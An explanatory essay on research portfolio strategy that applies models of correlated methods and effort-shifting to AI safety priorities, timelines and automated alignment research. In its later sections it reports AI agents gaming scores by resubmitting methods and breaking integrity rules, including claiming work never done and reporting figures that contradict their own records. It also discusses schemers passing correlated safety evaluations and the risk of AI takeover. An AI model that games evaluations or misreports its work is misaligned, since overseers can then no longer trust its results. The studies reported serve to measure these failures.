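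Suppose, for example, that two laboratories are competing for a prize and both can use a standard method with a 50% chance of success. The method will either work for both or fail for both. If both laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to win, so each has a 25% chance of the prize when both use the standard method. If one of them instead tried an independent method with a 30% chance of success, its chance of winning would fall to 22.5%. Both therefore use the standard method, and society has a 50% chance of a solution instead of the 65% it would have if they used different methods. One laboratory would switch only if the independent method's chance of success were above one third.

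This bias exists only because the unusual method is worse or more expensive. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that neither society nor firms care about correlation in itself. If the independent method also had a 50% chance of success, the second laboratory would switch without encouragement.

*The road not taken*, an article on firms' research portfolios, finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Dasgupta and Maskin hold the number of teams fixed and compare the teams' choices with the social ideal. The two results are compatible because competition can increase variety and still leave it below that ideal.

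*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) gives another reason why markets neglect alternatives. Some technologies are profitable now, while others will become profitable only later. If an inventor improves one of the later technologies today, someone else will usually improve it further before it can be sold profitably. Markets therefore favour research with immediate gains, and a social planner would choose a more diverse portfolio that produced faster growth.

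Suppose a technology will become profitable in ten years, and each year there is a 10% chance that a better version replaces the current one. Today's inventor has a 35% chance of still having the best version when sales begin. But if later versions build on the first, society can benefit from today's invention even when the inventor earns nothing. In that case, 35% is too low an estimate of the topic's survival probability. If a rival route succeeds first, however, nobody may need any version of the technology.

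Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers with different interests, skills and ideas, because some will work on alternatives that don't maximize profit. But their interests may not match the topics that most need work.

### Moving effort as evidence arrives

So far we have assumed that the field chooses the whole division of effort in advance. If it can move researchers later, it should value work that shows early which routes are worth pursuing.

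In the example where A has a 20% chance of being a dead end, the best fixed division of 20 years gives a 54.4% chance of reaching the goal. Suppose the first two years of work on A reveal whether it is a dead end. If it is, the field moves its remaining 18 years to B. If not, it divides the rest as in the original example. This raises the chance to 56.8%, a slightly larger gain than three extra years of effort would bring without the information. If the dead end becomes apparent only after ten years, the chance is 55.7%, because fewer years are left for B.

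The gain can be much larger when there are many routes. Suppose exactly one of four routes is right, and x years of work on it give a 0.2 × ln(1 + x) chance of success. A field that has 20 years of work to divide and can't tell which route is right should spend 5 years on each, for a 36% chance of success. If one year on a route shows whether it is right, the field can spend four years on trials and the remaining 16 on the right route, which raises its chance to 58%. The trials can be this small only because a year is enough to learn something. Where returns are S-shaped, a trial may have to be much larger before its failure is evidence against the route.

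Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, describes a funding model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which launching many projects and later abandoning a high proportion of them maximized the number of breakthroughs. This gave the portfolio a lower expected value than a policy designed to maximize that value, partly because evaluations cost money and the abandoned projects had used up resources. Parkkali added projects of different sizes to the model and found that the option to abandon large projects could help manage risk. The option to abandon small ones didn't reduce risk, which he attributed to the model's rigidity.

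What the field should do after a failure depends on how the routes are related. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, studies a case in which exactly one of two projects can succeed, so the results of either provide information about the other. For example, suppose projects A and B are equally likely to be the right one, and the right one has a 20% chance of succeeding in each year of work. After five years on A without success, the chance that A is right falls to 25% and the chance that B is right rises to 75%. If the projects were independent, A's failure would not change B's chance of success. If both might depend on the same false theory, A's failure would lower it.

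### When failure may mean a hard problem

Researchers who have failed on one route often can't tell whether they chose a bad route or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher in this position. At any time, the researcher can think of a new approach at a fixed cost, and can divide effort among the approaches found so far. Each new approach is valid with a known probability. An invalid approach never works, while a valid one eventually does, but takes longer if the problem is hard.

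If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach up to a fixed limit, abandon it for good and think of another. If not, the researcher should return to abandoned approaches. After working on the second approach for as long as the first, the researcher divides effort equally between them for a while before looking for a third. The amount of work each approach should get before the next search increases every time.

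In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of time if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. The researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12 and on both until 2.25, then starts a third.

Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability after new evidence, explains why the researcher returns to the first approach. By the time the researcher leaves that approach, its lack of success has raised the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 60% and lowered the chance that the approach is valid from 75% to 41%. After the same amount of unsuccessful work on the second approach, the chance that the problem is hard is 69%. Because a hard problem could explain why the first approach failed even if it was valid, its chance of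 being valid rises to 43%.

That doesn't make the first approach more productive, because even a valid approach takes longer on a hard problem. Its expected success rate falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516. But the expected rate for a new approach falls much more, from 1.05 to 0.98, and the researcher would have to spend resources to find one. So it becomes better to return briefly to the old approaches.

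The researcher in Wu's model also never stops looking for new approaches, provided that even hard problems are solvable. After a very long period of failure, all the approaches tried so far are almost certainly invalid. Work on an invalid approach reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the researcher's estimate of the difficulty moves back towards where it started. If hard problems are impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying.

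Wu then considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem but can't monitor which approaches the entrepreneur works on. The entrepreneur bears the cost of finding new approaches but gets only part of the reward for success, and so spends too long on each approach and tries too few. A larger share of the reward would broaden the search but leave less for the investor. If nobody is learning about the difficulty, the investor should offer the largest share for early success, because approaches found early may still be useful later. Learning has the opposite effect, because both become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, and the investor becomes willing to offer more to keep the search going.

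Wu's approaches all look equally promising at the start, unlike A and B. His model also lets researchers return to an old approach without penalty. In a real field, the people who worked on it may have left and their equipment may be gone. This is a reason to keep a few people on a route after its first failures if the field might return to it.

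## Which AI safety questions to leave for later

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of their work is on alignment, which means making these systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They have debated which questions can wait more than most researchers have, because they don't know when dangerous systems will arrive and because AI may soon do much of the research for them.

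### Ord's reasons for waiting

In his 2014 essay, Ord argued for postponing specific research mainly because the form of a distant threat is hard to see, a problem he called nearsightedness. For early work, he preferred activities whose benefits build up over time, such as correcting a field's course before it has gone far in the wrong direction, learning skills that stay useful for decades, or recruiting people who will then recruit others. Some research also has to go through a long series of stages, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

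When Ord was writing, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Recruitment looks very attractive over such a long period. If the effort it brings in grows by 20% a year, one hour spent recruiting becomes 95 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 hours after five. Researchers can also see the problem more clearly when the deadline is five years away. So the case for postponing specific research becomes much weaker as the deadline approaches.

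### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt put the question into a formula. He compared an early scenario (S), in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a late one (L), in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the chance of facing the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total relevant work people will have done by the time they need a solution. r enters the formula inversely because the model assumes logarithmic returns. People have decades longer to work on the late scenario, so r(L) is probably much larger than r(S), which favours early-scenario work.

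He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Eight estimated the relative probability after a discussion, and he had five estimates of each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
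| Work already done, late to early | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one, even though the early scenario was much less likely.

This calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts more. Someone who increases the work done so far by 1% then also increases the total at every later date by 1%. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the late scenario's extra decades no longer count against it. All that matters is how likely each scenario is and how large an increase one unit of work represents:

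p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

where h is the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late-scenario work comes out about half again as valuable. The two models are close relatives of additive and multiplicative later work, and he expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

He concluded that neither scenario deserved several orders of magnitude more attention than the other, and that the field might be doing too little work on the early one. He thought work on the late scenario was useful mainly for attracting more people, and that researchers should design it for that purpose. But he also thought too much work on the early scenario could give the impression that AI was certain to come soon. If it didn't, people might give less attention to the late scenario, which was more likely.

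The estimates behind the medians vary widely. In the direct model, the result is 0.12 using everyone's lowest figures and 153 using their highest. The result of 3.3 applies only to the next unit of work. If total work on the early scenario became 3.3 times as large and nothing else changed, its advantage would disappear.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, if it arrived within 70 years. Someone who now thought the two periods equally likely, and kept the other medians, would get 15 from the direct model and 3 from the growth model, both of which favour the early scenario. The other medians are also out of date, because researchers have done much more work on AI safety since 2015.

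### Does a short deadline make work more valuable?

By 2026, people were arguing about much nearer dates. Some thought safety researchers should concentrate on the possibility that AI could do all AI research within a couple of years. In that case, other people would have little time to help, so each person's contribution would matter more. The risk of AI systems taking control from humans might also be higher, so there would be more risk to reduce.

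Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, replies that this leaves out several advantages of longer timelines. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of work if a given scenario happens, separate from the scenario's probability. With more time, people can save money, train researchers and improve their understanding of the problem. But other institutions also have longer to act, so fewer good opportunities may remain.

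The note's more unusual argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth less in scenarios where other disasters are more likely. Even without a takeover, a small group of people might seize power, or a war or engineered pandemic might ruin the future. Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probabilities of avoiding four kinds of failure if AI doesn't take over, then multiplied those probabilities. The table gives the resulting value of the future on a scale where 1 means the world avoids all four failures.

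| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.043 |

(The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's last figure, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.) The value is lowest for 2045 mainly because both authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. It is lower for 2027 than for 2035 mainly because they think a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. They warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

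On these figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. Work on the 2027 scenario may still be more valuable because that scenario is more neglected. Suppose the total work on takeover risk will be five times as large by 2035 as by 2027. If returns are logarithmic, a year of work reduces the risk five times as much in the 2027 scenario and is worth 3.2 to 3.9 times as much overall. A researcher who can start immediately should then concentrate on the 2027 scenario unless the 2035 one is at least three or four times as likely.

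For a funder, the calculation changes because money can grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a fund would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after another eight years. The advantage of spending for the 2027 scenario would then fall from 3.2–3.9 times to 0.5–1.8 times, so it might no longer be an advantage.

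Forethought reaches much the same conclusion without this calculation. It thinks that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated two to ten years from now. It suggests that people who can work on the problem directly focus on the shorter end of that range and funders on the longer end. Forethought therefore accepts much of the neglectedness argument, at least for experienced researchers. But for work on making the future better if there is no takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years, because the world is then more likely to avoid takeover.

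People don't always have to choose one date. Researchers who prepare for AI to transform the world by 2027 gain experience that will still be useful if it takes longer. Outreach to high-school students is much less flexible, since few of them could become researchers by 2027. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the whole community's portfolio of work than for one person's choices. A scenario can therefore deserve some effort even if nobody considers it the most likely, as long as there is good reason to think its probability is above some minimum.

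### The case for leaving research to AI

Later AI systems may be able to do far more research than people can now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. They expect this growth to continue at least until AI surpasses human abilities. If it does, AI could soon provide most of the world's research effort.

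Suppose AI systems match the safety field's current yearly output in their first year, do ten times as much in their second and a hundred times as much in their third. Over those three years, they will have done 111 years' worth of work. If people have done ten years' worth, the AI systems do the same kind of work, and returns are logarithmic, then another year of human work is about a twelfth as valuable as it would be without AI. People could instead spend that year making sure that the AI systems work on the right questions.

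This argument is particularly tempting for what are sometimes called post-alignment problems, which would remain even if developers knew how to align AI. They include whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and how to avoid committing civilization permanently to mistaken values. Some are new forms of old philosophical questions on which philosophers have made little progress in centuries. Another ten years of ordinary research seems unlikely to settle all of these problems. People might do better to work on slowing AI development at the point where AI can help with such questions, or on making AI better at philosophy.

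AI may not be ready in time to help with the questions left for later. Developers can easily test whether an AI system has made a program run faster, but they have no comparable test for moral philosophy. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while its philosophy is still unreliable, and companies might build superintelligence before anyone has answered these questions. Even if an AI with human-level abilities could make progress on any question that people can, it might not finish before somebody had to make a decision.

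### Windows that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving every problem to superintelligence. Some problems will arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust, and some solutions will work only if people prepare them in advance. For example, people who don't know which country or company will lead may agree to share power on terms that the eventual leader would refuse. Once a country or company is clearly ahead, more research on a fair agreement won't make it sign.

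Institutions may also be too slow to use good advice when it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls about three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Faster research would not have let officials think or negotiate ten times as fast. An AI adviser could shorten some of the work, but if passing a law takes two years, a government has to start two years before the law is needed.

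Gans's idea of research on demand has the same limit. It works when an answer is useful as soon as someone gets it. If people then need years to build an institution or gain others' trust, the research has to come earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend some work to make later AI more useful, such as removing bureaucratic obstacles to using it in government.

### Answers that nobody can check

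Even if AI could do the research in time, people would have to know whether to believe the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. They think the plan could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if the AIs doing the research weren't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

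They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear test of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may be able to measure how honestly a model behaves in a laboratory, but somebody has to judge what this implies about a more capable model outside it. If people train AI to produce judgements they find convincing, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they don't notice.

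Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and that each study always clears a safe system but also clears a scheming one half the time. If ten independent studies clear the system, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance falls only to 33%. Each paper could report its own experiment fairly and the overall assessment could still be dangerously wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and may make the same mistakes.

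In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments helped change their minds. With AI safety, the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing which research directions deserve resources as a task that is hard to supervise, so a field that left this choice to AI might not find out that the AI had chosen badly. They see two main ways to train AI for such judgements. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into easier ones, but both methods have unsolved problems.

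### Alignment research with a score

The most encouraging evidence for leaving work to AI comes from problems that people can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Chen and Kirchner did this work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. For each behaviour, five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small language model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results before trying again.

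The AI researchers' score depended on three to five public tests, and they got no credit unless they improved every one. A separate evaluator kept one more test secret and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The highest-scoring method improved performance on the secret test for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let the AI researchers optimize only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so people's choice of tests mattered.

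They also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety for ideas on seven of the behaviours, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, on average after 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A better test of whether people were needed was to give the AIs human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that began with such an idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

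The AI researchers also cost less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human participants. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

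Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AIs doing the research resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported result. This is only partly reassuring, because the AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The study also didn't cover behaviours that nobody has learned to measure, and people have to find a problem of that kind before AI can work on it in this way.

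### Open-ended research

When AI has to decide what would count as a good answer, the results are much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what each agent had written.

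Human reviewers gave the two AI papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents searched the literature, fixed computer problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

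This was a small study, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months developing their own approaches to the same questions. Repeating one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents didn't get stuck, which suggests that experts can underestimate AI's engineering ability even when they are right about its research judgement.

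In a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists to propose 15 follow-up studies to published or recent papers in fields such as plasma physics, materials science and quantum computing. The scientists specified what a successful study would have to include. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers, none of which met every condition. In 114 of them, the grader found at least one breach of the integrity rules, such as claiming work the agent had never done or reporting numbers that contradicted its own records.

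One missing record was enough for a paper to fail, so the results on individual requirements are also useful. Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the two earlier studies of AI researchers, met 60% of the scientific and documentation requirements, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% and GPT-6 Astra 84%. On the integrity requirements, Opus 4.8 scored 65%, Opus 5.5 90% and Astra 98%. Astra was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution about its own results. Still, a planner who used Opus 4.8's failures to predict what AI will be able to do in two years would probably be too pessimistic.

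Those agents received a question from a scientist, whereas the system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions within a broad area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but low on novelty, and nobody had checked these ratings against human decisions. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) likewise reports that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Chen and colleagues found something similar for sycophancy, where 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. The technique worked well, but if all the AI researchers in a field overlooked the same things, adding more of them wouldn't help much.

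The case for leaving the search for better training methods to AI is fairly good when people have several reliable tests. It is much weaker for choosing the questions, building the tests and deciding what the results imply. AI may take over more of this work as it improves, but people will need a way to tell when it has become good enough.

### Three topics compared

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose three topics are equally valuable if needed. One is reducing known failures such as sycophancy, another is learning how to check AI safety research, and the last is whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to

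survival probability / (human work + AI work),

counting only work that people or AI will have done by the deadline. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column sets the value for known failures to 1.

| Topic | Survival probability | Deadline | Human years by then | AI years by then | Relative value of another year now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 30% | After AI has done most of the research | 500 | 4,500 | 1 |
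| Moral status of AI | 90% | After AI has done most of the research | 20 | 1,980 | 7.5 |
| Checking AI research | 80% | Before people rely on AI research | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Work on known failures comes last because a general method may replace much of it and because AI can already do it well. Research on checking comes first mainly because people need it before they can safely rely on AI for the rest. Changing any one of the survival probabilities to any figure between 20% and 100% leaves the ranking the same.

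The deadline for research on moral status can change the order. Suppose governments write the first laws on the subject before AI can do useful research on it, and those laws are very hard to change. The 1,980 years of AI work would then come too late to matter. Another year of human work would become a hundred times as valuable, raising the topic's score to 750 and moving it from second place to first.

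Research on moral status can score higher even if the early deadline is unlikely. If the early deadline has a 10% chance and the later one a 90% chance, the average score for moral status research is about 82, compared with 67 for research on checking. This advantage would disappear after about five more researcher-years on moral status, so it would justify a small project but not moving the whole field.

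The result also depends on whether people can use the AI work. If they can't tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones, 1,980 years of AI research might be worth only a tenth as much. Research on moral status would then score 69, almost the same as research on checking, even with the later deadline. If AI builds on what people have already learned, so that its work multiplies theirs, the score goes back up to 750.
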